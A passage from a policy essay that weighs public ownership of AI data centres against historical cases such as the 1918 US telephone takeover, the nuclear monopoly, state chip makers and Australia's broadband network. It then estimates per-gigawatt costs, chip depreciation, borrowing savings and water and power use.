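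Customers paid more. Within a month Burleson had introduced installation charges of $5 to $15, which AT&T had wanted for years. He justified them as a way to save scarce labour and materials, but kept a charge of $3.50 after the war. Long-distance rates went up 20% in January 1919, and he approved an increase in local rates in March. The increases came to about $50 million and caused a lot of anger, because supporters of government control had argued that a government with no need for profit would charge less. State regulators challenged the local increases but lost in the Supreme Court.

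Wartime inflation was probably the main cause of the government's losses. AT&T vice-president Nathan Kingsbury testified that wages had risen about 50% during the war, that copper had doubled in price by 1917, and that new capital cost close to 7%. He said the government lost money because it couldn't raise rates as quickly as costs rose. AT&T wanted to keep the higher rates, so he had a reason to say this, but a private network would have faced the same costs.

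Relations with the workforce were bad too. Burleson believed that government employees had no right to strike, but telephone workers in New England went on strike in April 1919, and telegraph operators followed in June. Burleson told Wilson that meeting the Boston operators' demands across the country would cost the Bell companies nearly $40 million a year and the independents nearly $12 million. Service also deteriorated. Officials and telephone companies blamed shortages and the loss of skilled workers to the army.

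The final deficit was fairly small. The government owed AT&T $13 million, but the company waived $4 million of that. The government also paid about $4 million to other companies, which brought its total bill to roughly $13 million, less than 1% of the value Burleson had put on all the companies' property.

The takeover may have had a more lasting effect on competition. In 1913 AT&T had promised the government it would stop buying direct competitors. Burleson reversed this policy by ordering rival companies to plan mergers, and approved 34 of them. AT&T's share of the market grew from about half in 1907 to 80% in 1934, and Janson and Yoo argue that Burleson's policy was an important and neglected reason. The 34 mergers are unlikely to explain the whole increase, but they removed competitors that the earlier agreement had protected.

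### Why the government let go

The law gave the president control only until the ratification of a peace treaty, and the bill's sponsor, James Aswell, had promised Congress that the takeover would be temporary. By mid-1919 almost nobody still supported government control. AT&T and the independent companies wanted their networks back. State regulators wanted to set local rates again, and the unions thought they could get better terms from private employers. Even Aswell said he owed Congress an apology if government control meant higher rates. The companies got their lines back at midnight on 31 July 1919.

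Janson and Yoo also give two general reasons for the failure. They think governments struggle to control costs, and that state companies find it hard to raise risk capital because they can't sell shares to investors willing to take risks. In their view, utility regulation works best in industries such as water and gas, where the technology hardly changes and the pipes are already in the ground.

The political explanation is convincing, but one year of wartime inflation is weak evidence for the general claims, especially since the companies' own managers still ran the network. AT&T also kept investing, installing 168,000 telephones in the first quarter of 1919 at a cost of about $25 million, based on Kingsbury's average of $150 each. Studies of later telephone privatisations are better evidence about efficiency because they cover many companies in peacetime.

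The evidence from Europe is more persuasive on technical change. European governments had invested heavily in telegraphs, and they tried to protect that investment from the telephone even when they controlled both. A state that owned a large stock of AI chips could have a similar reason to discourage a better technology.

### What applies to AI infrastructure

Chips are a poor match for either case because they go out of date quickly. The depreciation rate in AT&T's contract implies that its equipment would last about 17 years on average. New devices also improved existing wires. A British telegraph wire carried one message at a time in 1870, and by 1895 some could carry six. Much of the progress in AI hardware comes from new chips, so the owner has to keep buying them. Burleson's plan to pay for the network over 25 years was reasonable for poles and copper. But if a government bought AI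 chips on the same terms and they needed replacing every five years, it would have to buy four more generations before it had paid off the first.

Telephone companies also needed constant investment. Kingsbury told Congress they had to "keep on building all the time every day". The British state struggled to keep investing even in telegraphs. In 1873 the Treasury began to refuse new offices that might lose money unless local people guaranteed the cost, and between 1874 and 1878 the number of postal telegraph offices rose by only five. This was a sensible response to the losses, and telegrams still got through. A similar freeze would do much more damage to a publicly owned AI cloud, because its competitors would keep buying faster chips.

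Britain's method of valuation would be even riskier if applied to data centres. Suppose a site earns $300 million a year before replacing any chips, and needs to spend $200 million a year on replacements. Its real profit is $100 million, so at 20 times profits it would cost $2 billion. If the owner could put off all the replacements during the valuation year, the price would be $6 billion. A government could guard against this by using several years' accounts and inspecting the equipment, but it might not have time to do so in a crisis or before an election.

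The prospect of a takeover can also reduce investment. British telegraph companies invested very little new capital after 1865, more than four years before the Post Office took over. Chip sales are growing so fast that even a two-year pause in buying could leave an AI company far behind. A government seriously considering a purchase would do better to decide quickly or guarantee that owners would recover the cost of new investment.

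A buyer would also need to find out who else had rights over the assets. Data centres have landlords, lenders, power suppliers and customers with reserved capacity, and some could have claims as expensive as those of the British railways. The United States avoided much of this problem in 1918 by leaving owners and managers in place, but it had to guarantee the companies' returns.

The old cases are a better guide to fibre and undersea cables, which last for decades and can carry more data when their owners upgrade the equipment at each end. However, Burleson's best argument for a single network is now much weaker, because customers of different internet companies can already reach each other without needing two connections, as telephone users did in 1918.

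Data centres would also pose a harder political problem than telegraphs did. A telegraph wire had one main use, and Parliament could set the same low price for everyone. A public cloud would serve scientists, start-ups, hospitals and the armed forces, which have very different needs but would all have reasons to ask for cheap computing time. If the government charged below cost, it would lose money, as the British telegraphs did. Low prices would also attract more work than the chips could handle, so the government would have to decide who got to use them first.

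## What do nuclear power and state computer makers show?

Telegraphs and telephones were established businesses when governments took them over. Nuclear technology and computers are closer to AI, since both were new and changing quickly, and governments feared that a rival would get ahead. The United States at first owned all nuclear fuel and the plants that made it, then let private companies into the industry over the next two decades. France and Britain put public money into computer and chip companies that struggled to survive. In 1987, Taiwan put public money into a chip company that became the world's most important chip manufacturer.

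### A monopoly of bomb material

In August 1946 the US Congress gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the country's fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, such as plutonium and enriched uranium). The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* entitled anyone who already had some to compensation, and the Commission could let them store it on their premises. The Commission also became the only lawful owner of plants that made such material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

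The rules for uranium ore were lighter. Companies could mine and own it, but they usually needed a licence to sell or export it once it had left the ground. Congress therefore required public ownership only from the point where the material could be used in a bomb.

Companies and universities did most of the work in the government's plants, an arrangement that began with the wartime Manhattan Project. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State until General Electric took over in 1946. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, according to the National Academies. By law, companies that made fissile material for the Atomic Energy Commission had to report on their work, allow frequent inspections, follow the Commission's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting. The president decided each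 year how much fissile material they would make.

This gave the Commission the residual control rights without requiring it to employ all the engineers, and it made contractors replaceable. The contractor at the main laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, changed from DuPont to Monsanto in 1945 and to Union Carbide in 1948, while the government owned the laboratory throughout.

A public cloud could hire contractors in the same way, but probably not as cheaply. Contractors in the 1940s had no commercial market for plutonium, and DuPont accepted a profit of one dollar for its wartime work. A cloud company would have to take engineers away from paying customers, so it would presumably want a much larger profit.

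### Why Congress let companies in

The complete monopoly lasted eight years. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes its end mostly to the Cold War, since the United States had no urgent need for more electricity. Officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first and win over countries short of energy. American companies also complained that they could develop very little while the technical data stayed secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave them access to much of the data and let them own reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel.

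In 1954, competition with rival states was a reason to end the US state monopoly on nuclear power, though people now often cite it as a reason to nationalise AI. The competition wasn't good evidence that private ownership worked better, because the British and Soviet programmes were both state-owned. Some Democrats in Congress drew the opposite conclusion and wanted the US government to build reactors itself. Their 1956 bill for six public reactors, each with a different design, narrowly failed.

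The government kept paying for much of nuclear development after 1954. The Commission offered free research in its own laboratories, subsidies for companies' research, and seven years' free use of fuel, while utilities paid to build the plants. Insurance was a bigger problem, because private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. General Electric threatened to stop work on a reactor in Illinois unless Congress provided more cover. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover, so taxpayers would bear nearly 90% of the largest insured loss. By 1962 companies had six sizeable reactors running, two of them built without subsidies, but nuclear power was still far from competitive with fossil fuels.

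The United States allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in August 1964. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) preserved the government's power to regulate the material and control its export, so the government could still decide who got the fuel and what they did with it.

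The US government did not privatise the company that ran its uranium enrichment plants until 1998. The company closed its last plant in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* argues that infrastructure this basic is too important to run at the lowest possible cost. The case is a fair warning about selling the main domestic supplier of something essential. But the plants used a process from the 1940s that needed far more electricity than competitors' centrifuges, so any owner would have struggled without paying to replace them.

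### One agency that promoted and regulated

The 1954 Act gave the Commission three jobs: making weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power, and protecting the public from its dangers. Walker and Wellock conclude that a single agency could not do all three properly.

In 1956, a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's independent safety advisers reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The Commission approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the utilities resolved the safety questions before the reactor started. It refused to give Michigan's governor the advisers' report. In 1966, some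 of the reactor's fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

A more serious dispute concerned emergency cooling. By the late 1960s reactors had grown so large that a melting core might break through the containment building, so safety depended on getting water to the core quickly after a pipe broke. The Commission nevertheless diverted money from emergency cooling research to an advanced type of reactor it wanted to develop. In experiments in late 1970 and early 1971, steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

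The experimental core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result didn't prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the Commission tried to keep the result from becoming known, even to the congressional committee that oversaw its work. Utilities were pressing it to license reactors faster, and it was seeking President Nixon's support for the advanced reactor. When the news came out, critics demanded that all 11 operating plants shut down. The Commission's hearings on emergency cooling lasted 135 days and further damaged its reputation.

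In 1974 Congress divided the Commission into a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Public distrust was one reason, and Nixon also wanted an agency that would license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo. Congressional staff had considered a split in 1956 and advised against it, mainly because they doubted that enough qualified people would take purely regulatory jobs.

Walker and Wellock also credit the old Commission with 20 years of conscientious regulation, and most plants released far less radioactivity than its limits allowed. But the Commission didn't own the commercial reactors it licensed, so its duty to make the industry succeed was apparently enough by itself to weaken its oversight. A government that owned the AI data centres it regulated would also have a financial reason to overlook problems.

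### France's computer companies

French leaders saw computers, like nuclear weapons, as something an independent country had to make for itself. In 1964 the American company General Electric bought control of Machines Bull, France's largest computer maker. The US government also delayed the sale of powerful American computers to the French nuclear weapons programme. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government responded with Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry. The government merged two smaller companies to form CII and put Robert Galley, who came from France's atomic energy commission, in charge of the programme.

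Private electronics groups owned most of CII. The state paid for much of its research, spending several hundred million francs in the first five years, and pressed ministries to buy its machines. One of its first computers was an American design built under licence. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, concludes that the government had hoped to avoid an "arsenal system" but became CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. This helps to explain why CII never became a strong commercial company. Orders from ministries kept it in business but gave its managers little practice in winning other customers.

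In 1975 the French government agreed to merge CII, in which it controlled 24%, with Honeywell Bull, the American-owned successor to Machines Bull. French shareholders got 53% of the merged company, although Time magazine reported the deal as an American takeover. The government also promised the new company about 1.2 billion francs in subsidies.

President François Mitterrand's government nationalised the computer maker Bull in 1982, along with many other large businesses and most banks. The government wanted to rebuild the French electronics industry, but customers were already starting to replace large computers with cheap personal ones. Bull lost 6.8 billion francs in 1990. In 1994 the European Commission allowed the French state to put 11.1 billion francs of capital into the company, and the state began to sell its shares soon afterwards.

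Private computer makers suffered from the same change. Wang went bankrupt in 1992, and IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. State ownership therefore probably didn't cause Bull's decline, but it made taxpayers cover the losses.

France had much more success with nuclear power. Its state-owned electricity company ordered dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, and by 1990 nuclear plants produced about three-quarters of the country's electricity. The state was the only important customer, and a reactor could run for decades before a better one replaced it. Computers and AI chips have important customers besides the state, and better models replace them much sooner.

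### Inmos and TSMC

In 1978 Britain's National Enterprise Board, a state investment agency, promised £50 million to Inmos, a start-up that planned to make memory chips and processors. The Board wanted to give Britain a place in a market that American and Japanese companies dominated. It paid half the money at the start. Margaret Thatcher's new government hesitated over the rest and released it in 1980, after Inmos, which also had a factory in Colorado, agreed to put its British factory in South Wales, where jobs were scarce.

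Inmos's best-known product, the transputer, was a processor designed to work with many others at once, as AI chips do now. But it was unusual and hard to program, and Inmos earned most of its income from memory chips. In 1984 the government sold its 76% stake to Thorn EMI, a British electronics and music company, for about £95 million. Memory prices then collapsed. In 1989 Thorn EMI passed Inmos on to SGS-Thomson, whose main owners were French and Italian state-controlled companies.

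The usual explanations are the delay over funding, the cost of running two factories, and bad timing. The delay resulted directly from public ownership, since Inmos needed more money just as an election brought in a government that didn't believe in the project. However, the state seems to have recovered much or all of what it paid for its shares, and Inmos engineers later helped start other chip companies around Bristol, including the AI chip designer Graphcore.

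Taiwan's government spent longer preparing. In 1976 its industrial research institute licensed an old chip-making process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. Officials later recruited Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, to run the institute and turn its research into an industry. In 1987 he founded TSMC with staff and a pilot factory from the institute. A government fund supplied 48% of the capital, and the Dutch electronics company Philips supplied 27.5% along with technology. Taiwanese investors provided the rest, some of them under pressure from officials.

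| Company | State's share | Public money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CII, France | 24% in 1975 | Several hundred million francs in its first five years | Merged with Honeywell Bull |
| Bull, France | Majority from 1982 | 11.1 billion francs of capital approved in 1994, after earlier support | Heavy losses, then gradual privatisation |
| Inmos, Britain | 76% in 1984 | £50 million promised at the start, with more support later | Sold to Thorn EMI |
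| TSMC, Taiwan | 48% in 1987, about 6% now | Roughly $100 million at the start | Makes over 90% of the most advanced chips |

Taiwan's government let Chang run TSMC as a business and didn't use it to supply ministries, which may have mattered more to its success than the size of the state's share or its formal control. The government's share was smaller than Britain's in Inmos but twice France's in CII, so its size doesn't explain the success. Formal control doesn't explain it either, since a 48% holder whose officials can pressure the other investors has a lot of power.

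Foreign customers are a better explanation, but only a partial one. Taiwan had few companies that designed chips, so TSMC had to sell to Americans who could go elsewhere if its quality or prices were poor. It also designed no chips of its own, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. But Inmos sold abroad too, and Singapore's state-backed Chartered Semiconductor, founded the same year as TSMC, 1987, made chips for foreign customers and often lost money. An Abu Dhabi state investor bought it in 2009. Demanding customers can expose a weak state company sooner, but can't make it good. TSMC also had an experienced founder, and it started just as many American companies were beginning to design chips without owning factories.

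TSMC is good evidence that a state can help to start a world-class chip company. It is weak evidence for permanent state ownership, because Taiwan's government sold most of its stake as the company grew, and it offers even less evidence about taking over a company that is already successful.

### What oil states learned about owning the site

TSMC got technology from RCA and Philips and then developed its own. Many oil-producing states found it much harder to do the same. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these states with governments that now buy "sovereign" AI systems from American companies. Middle Eastern countries still depended on foreign expertise after they nationalised their oil, partly because foreign companies had trained local workers to operate particular machines and had kept engineering and research elsewhere. A government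 that couldn't properly scrutinise the companies' work had little real authority over them.

Control of the market mattered too. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, a British-led boycott cut off most of its buyers, and production fell by more than 90% within two years. After a coup in 1953, Iran still formally owned the oil, but a group of foreign companies ran the main fields and sold their output.

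Owners of data centres could face a similar problem with software. Yew and colleagues point out that Nvidia charges at least $4,500 per chip per year for a commercial licence for some of its AI development tools. At that price, a state with 10,000 chips would pay $45 million a year. The more its engineers relied on the tools, the harder it would be to switch to another supplier's chips.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with oil is imperfect, because oil companies came to buy something the host country had, while AI companies come to sell. A state that owns a data centre is therefore probably in a weaker position than an oil state was. Oil states gained much more control in the 1970s, when buyers badly needed their oil. A state that seized a foreign company's data centre would not have that leverage over its chip supplier.

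### Why compute is unlike plutonium

The American government's nuclear monopoly was unusually easy to create. In 1946 it already owned the plants that produced almost all the country's fissile material, so it had little left to buy. A government that wanted a monopoly on AI compute would have to take over a working industry, because five American companies own most of the world's supply and use it to serve paying customers.

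Compute also has no equivalent of the minimum quantity of plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a bomb. That minimum allowed the 1946 Act to exempt small research facilities. Fewer chips can often train the same model more slowly, and training keeps getting cheaper. If the cost halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $125 million in two years. Any legal threshold based on compute would therefore need frequent revision.

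AI chips also differ from fissile material in civilian demand. Fissile material had almost no commercial use in 1946, and the state monopoly on it began to weaken once companies wanted to build power stations. Companies already use AI chips for work as varied as medical research and customer service, so a state monopoly on chips would face the same commercial pressure from the start.

The few factories that make advanced chips, and the machines they need, are the closest match to the old plutonium plants. But most are abroad, so Congress couldn't declare them public property as it did with Hanford's output. The 1946 Act's lighter treatment of uranium ore is easier to apply to chips, because a government can license their sale and export without owning them. The Cairo Review essay predicts that American AI developers will end up much like defence contractors, with private owners, security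 clearances, compulsory reporting, and priority for the government in a crisis.

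## What would public ownership of compute cost?

A publicly owned data centre with one gigawatt of computing power would cost about $44 billion to build and around $9 billion a year to own and run. Most of the money would go on chips that could lose half their value within three years. It is harder to say whether a government would pay more than a company for the same site, because no government has taken over a large commercial AI cloud. The closest evidence comes from telephone companies that states sold in the 1980s and 1990s, and from a broadband network that Australia's government built.

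### What changed when states sold their telephone companies

*Does Ownership or Competition Matter?* (Ros, 1999) used data from 1986 to 1995 and a fixed-effects model, which removes permanent differences between countries by comparing each country with itself over time. *Telecommunications privatization and tariff rebalancing* (Ros and Banerjee, 2000) reports that the sample covered more than 100 countries, and that where private investors owned at least half of the main telephone company, there were about 34% more lines per 100 people and 98% more lines per employee. Competition raised lines per employee by 43% but had no significant effect on the number of lines. In countries with a GDP below $10,000 a head, Ros found no evidence that private ownership made networks grow faster.

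The results for poorer countries alone are less favourable to private ownership. *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Telecommunications Markets* (Wallsten, 1999) studied 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. They averaged 4.45 telephone lines per 100 people. Privatisation without an independent regulator was associated with a fall of about 1.45 lines per 100 people, or about a third of that average. With a regulator, the fall was only about 0.2. Each mobile operator competing with the main company was associated with 0.18 more lines per 100 people and a local call about one US cent cheaper.

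Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies define privatisation. Wallsten counted a company as private once the government had sold any of it, while Ros required at least half. Using data from 1990 to 2001, Li and Xu (2004) found in *The Impact of Privatization and Competition in the Telecommunications Sector* that sales giving private owners control substantially improved productivity and expanded networks, while partial sales that left the state in control had no significant effect. More competition also helped, and privatisation expanded networks more where there was competition.

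All these studies have a selection problem, because governments choose when to sell. Private companies will look worse than they are if governments sell mostly when service is bad, and better if they sell when the economy is improving. Ros tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on influences on the decision to sell that don't affect telephone service directly. Wallsten treated the reforms as independent of performance but acknowledged that this was almost certainly wrong.

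Governments also made other changes when they privatised telephone companies. Mexico let its company raise prices substantially before selling it in 1990, then required the new owners to expand the network by an average of 12% a year for four years. When Ros and Banerjee controlled for prices in 23 countries, privatisation was still associated with about 28% less unmet demand for telephones. But a residential price 10% above the average was also associated with about 4% less unmet demand, since companies had more reason to install lines that would cover their costs.

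Later research suggests that privatisation does not have the same effect everywhere. *The Privatization of the Fixed-Line Telecommunications Operator* (Gasmi, Maingard and colleagues, 2013) examined 108 countries and found that the results depended heavily on the region. Estache's *Infrastructure "Privatization"* (2020) reports that in electricity, water and transport, the early gains from privatisation often faded where there was little competition.

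None of this research measures what happens when a state buys a successful private company. Still, it suggests that a government would risk more by merging the big clouds into a state monopoly than by running a public cloud alongside them, because a merger would end competition as well as private control. If Li and Xu's result also holds when a state buys shares instead of selling them, a minority stake that leaves managers in charge, such as the US government's stake in Intel, should have little effect on efficiency.

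### Australia's broadband network

In 2009 Australia's Labor government set up NBN Co, a state-owned company, to build a national broadband network and sell capacity on it to retail internet companies. The original plan was to run optical fibre to most homes and businesses for about A$44 billion. The government expected to recover its costs and make a modest return, according to Delimiter (2016), an Australian technology news site.

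The Coalition, which won the 2013 election, thought it could finish the network sooner and more cheaply by using existing copper wires for the last part of many connections. It promised to finish in 2016 for A$29.5 billion. The government declared the network complete in 2020, at a cost of A$57 billion, according to a blog post on longform.social. That was nearly twice the Coalition's budget and 30% more than the original one. NBN Co is now replacing much of the copper with fibre, so the country is paying for some connections twice.

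The Australian government put A$29.5 billion of equity into the National Broadband Network and lent it another A$19.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *National Broadband Network* (2016) forecast that financing the network would cost the government A$2.1 billion a year by 2026–27. Most of this was interest on the money the government had borrowed to buy its shares, and the budget papers didn't show the cost separately.

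NBN Co was supposed to recover its costs from customers, but that would have made fast connections too expensive for many people. A columnist on the opinion site Independent Australia argued for years that the government would eventually have to write off about A$25 billion. NBN Co (2026) reported that by the end of 2025 the government had contributed A$32.2 billion of equity and the company had accumulated losses of A$36.5 billion.

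Australia's National Broadband Network (NBN) connects about 8.47 million premises, according to iTnews' *Fibre now the "dominant" tech in NBN Co's network mix*. The A$57 billion works out at roughly A$6,700 per premises. NBN Co reports that 41% of services were on plans of at least 100 megabits per second by the end of 2025, and that it earned A$4.46 billion before interest, tax and depreciation on revenue of A$5.92 billion in the year to June 2026. Budde, in *NBN's success vindicates original vision*, sees the results as proof that fibre was the right choice from the start.

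The results show that people want fast fibre connections, but not that the project was a good investment. Earnings of A$4.46 billion are about 8% of A$57 billion, and the company still has to pay interest and replace equipment out of them. However, as well as making a profit, the government wanted to connect remote places that a private company would probably have left out, and some of the losses came from doing so.

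The change of design is a better argument against state ownership than the losses are. A private company can also choose the wrong technology, but it is much less likely to change technology halfway through construction because of an election. A public data centre would face the same risk, since it would take about two years to build and its chips would need replacing within one or two parliamentary terms.

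### When the owner can't let a company fail

An organisation has a soft budget constraint if it can expect someone else to cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term to explain why state companies in socialist economies wasted so much. Managers knew the government would rescue their companies, so they had less reason to control costs.

Suppose the managers of a public data centre could prevent a $50 million overrun with $10 million worth of effort, for example by renegotiating a construction contract. If the data centre had to pay for the overrun itself, the effort would leave it $40 million better off. But if the finance ministry usually covered nine-tenths of any overrun, the effort would save the data centre only $5 million. The managers would do better to let the overrun happen, and taxpayers would pay the other $45 million.

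NBN Co's accounts show how much a state company can depend on its owner. NBN Co (2024) valued its assets on the usual assumption that it would stay in business, because its directors expected the government to keep directing it in line with government policy. The government put in another A$1.19 billion in the year to June 2025. TPG Telecom, a competitor, accused NBN Co of building over existing networks in Canberra, where upgrades cost almost A$6,600 per home or business, according to ChannelNews' *NBN Reduces Losses to $963m Despite $1.19bn Government Top-Up*.

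This doesn't prove that NBN Co wastes money. Its finance chief says it cut operating costs by 3% in the year to June 2026. Private companies can also have soft budgets when the government can't credibly refuse to help them. Banks did in 2008, and an AI company that hospitals and armies relied on might expect a rescue too.

A small public cloud for researchers could probably close without causing a crisis, because its users could move elsewhere. But no minister could let a state cloud stop if it ran the tax system, the hospitals and the army's computers. Costs are therefore most likely to get out of hand in essential services, which is also where the case for owning compute is strongest. Britain's telegraphs had the same problem, and taxpayers covered their losses for decades.

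### The price of a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Chips and other computing equipment account for $30 billion of this, and land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment make up the rest. In 2025 the research firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia said $50–60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

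The annual cost is the capital multiplied by a rate that covers depreciation and interest, plus power and other running costs. Epoch AI calls this rate a "capital recovery factor", and it works like the annual payment on a mortgage. The factor is 0.24 for servers, so each dollar spent on them costs 24 cents a year. It is 0.13 for buildings because they last longer.

For electricity, Epoch AI assumes that servers use 71% of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other equipment add 14%. A one-gigawatt site would use about 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, at a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

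| Cost | Calculation | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 30 × 0.24 | 7.2 |
| Land, buildings and other equipment | 14 × 0.13 | 1.8 |
| Electricity | 7.1 billion kWh × $0.0834 | 0.6 |
| Total before staff, maintenance and taxes | | 9.6 |

Epoch AI's own model includes staff, maintenance and taxes but gives a lower total of about $8.5 billion, so its assumed capital costs must be lower. The lifetime of the computing equipment affects the cost far more than the price of electricity does. In the model, the annual cost is $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

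Public budgets are small by comparison. The £2 billion that Britain plans to spend on public compute by 2030 would pay for building roughly 60 megawatts at these prices, or for running a one-gigawatt site for about four months. The European Union's planned €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" would pay for about half a gigawatt.

The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and worldwide spending will be almost $1 trillion, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Even these companies are nearing the limit of what they can pay for out of income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A government that nationalised these companies would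 have to take over that spending or let their computing clusters fall behind.

Buying existing data centres would probably cost more than building new ones, because owners would want to be paid for the profits they were giving up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical 100-megawatt American data centre is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. At that price, buying one gigawatt of capacity would cost $100 billion, more than twice the cost of building it.

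The estimate covers 12 years of operation plus a final value, and it depends on how much customers will pay for computing time. If a chip shortage has pushed prices up temporarily, a government that buys now could pay for profits that never arrive. But a government that builds instead has to wait about two years for the site, so if it is in a hurry, it might do better to rent capacity while it builds.

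### How quickly the chips lose value

A chip loses value when a newer one does more work for the same money. Suppose performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. After three years, a dollar buys 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2, times as much computing power. A three-year-old chip should then sell for no more than about 46% of its original price, even if it works perfectly. The table applies this to the $30 billion of equipment in a one-gigawatt site. The rates of improvement are assumptions, chosen to show how much the result depends on them.

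| Assumed yearly improvement in performance per dollar | Value after three years, $ billion | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.4 | 42% |
| 30% | 13.7 | 54% |
| 40% | 10.9 | 64% |

Real prices could fall faster or more slowly. Old chips are worth less because they use more electricity for the same work and have fewer years left. But when new chips are scarce, buyers may still pay well for old ones.

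A university could train small models on old chips for years, and a ministry could use them to run a chatbot. But a state that wants to keep up with the leading AI developers would have to find billions of dollars for replacements from its annual budgets.

### Can a state borrow its way to cheaper compute?

Supporters of public ownership can reply that governments borrow more cheaply than companies, as Burleson argued in 1918, and can wait longer for a return. The savings from cheaper borrowing depend on how long the asset lasts.

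Suppose a company has to pay investors 9% a year and a government can borrow at 4%. Each buys an asset for $30 billion and pays for it in equal annual instalments over its useful life.

| Asset costing $30 billion | Useful life | Company's yearly cost at 9%, $ billion | Government's yearly cost at 4%, $ billion | Government's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre network | 40 years | 2.8 | 1.5 | 46% |
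| AI chips | 5 years | 7.7 | 6.7 | 13% |
| AI chips that sit idle for their first year | 4 years | 9.3 | 8.3 | 11% |

Cheap borrowing nearly halves the annual cost of the fibre, since most of what the company pays is interest. It saves proportionally less on chips, because most of their cost is the purchase price. If the government left its chips idle for a year, it would pay $8.3 billion for each year of use, more than the $7.7 billion a company would pay if it used them immediately.

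Chips rarely sit idle for long, because they normally arrive at the end of construction, but delays are still expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, mainly because the revenue comes later. They contrast OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips six months after the first delivery, with the EU's gigafactories, where construction hadn't begun more than a year after the announcement.

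That comparison is a little unfair, since the EU programme has to satisfy many governments and the Texas project had started earlier. State involvement doesn't always slow construction. The United Arab Emirates, where the state is closely involved in the largest project, has the shortest average construction time of the ten countries studied, at about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States.

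The government's saving is also partly illusory, because public ownership moves risk to taxpayers without removing it. A company's investors want 9% partly because they could lose their money. Lenders to the government accept 4% because taxpayers will repay them even if the data centre fails. The government does save money if investors are charging too much for the risk, but with AI chips the risk is large and hard to estimate.

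An owner that can wait longer for a return gains more from holding land, buildings and a grid connection than from holding chips, which lose value every year. If a government owned only the site and let companies bring their own chips, it would borrow cheaply for the long-lasting assets, and the companies would bear the risk of their chips becoming obsolete. The government would control who used the site, but would need a contract to control what they did there.

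### Water and electricity

People living near a data centre may also have to share their water and electricity with it. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, modelled the effects of a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia chips in the United Arab Emirates, Bangladesh, India and Kenya. State-led AI commitments in poorer and emerging countries, which they define to include the Gulf states, exceeded $200 billion between 2024 and 2026.

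A cluster this size needs only 1.3 megawatts for its servers. With evaporative cooling in the Emirates, it would consume 34.3 million litres of water a year. A one-gigawatt site cooled the same way would use about 26 billion litres a year at full power, as much as roughly 144,000 people use at the country's average of 500 litres per person a day. Much of the country's drinking water comes from desalination plants, which use a lot of energy. Immersion cooling, which submerges the equipment in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, would cut the water use by 98%.

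Carbon emissions depend mainly on how the country generates its electricity. The cluster would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in Bangladesh, which burns mostly gas and coal, but 1,964 tonnes in Kenya and 412 in Sweden. These estimates use national averages, and Syed and colleagues describe them as suitable for comparing countries, not for planning a particular site.

The differences come from location and technology, so nationalising an existing data centre in Dhaka wouldn't change its emissions. But a government that wants compute under its own control usually wants it at home, where it can't use Sweden's cleaner electricity. It could reduce emissions by keeping only sensitive work at home and renting capacity abroad for the rest.

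Syed and colleagues argue that no country can maximise control over its AI, minimise environmental damage and keep water and power affordable for its citizens at the same time. Their four modelled cases can't establish a general rule, but they show that these goals conflict where water or power is already short. Bangladesh already rations electricity, and more than a fifth of its land floods in an average year. Its draft AI policy calls for the government to buy chips centrally but doesn't consider where to put them or how to cool them.

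One proposal is for poorer countries to use small models. Adapting one on eight chips for a week takes 1.7 megawatt-hours, while training a frontier model on 25,000 chips for 90 days takes 68,850 megawatt-hours. This is sensible for a health ministry that needs a chatbot in the local language. But it gives a country less independence than the energy comparison suggests, because someone else has to train the original model.

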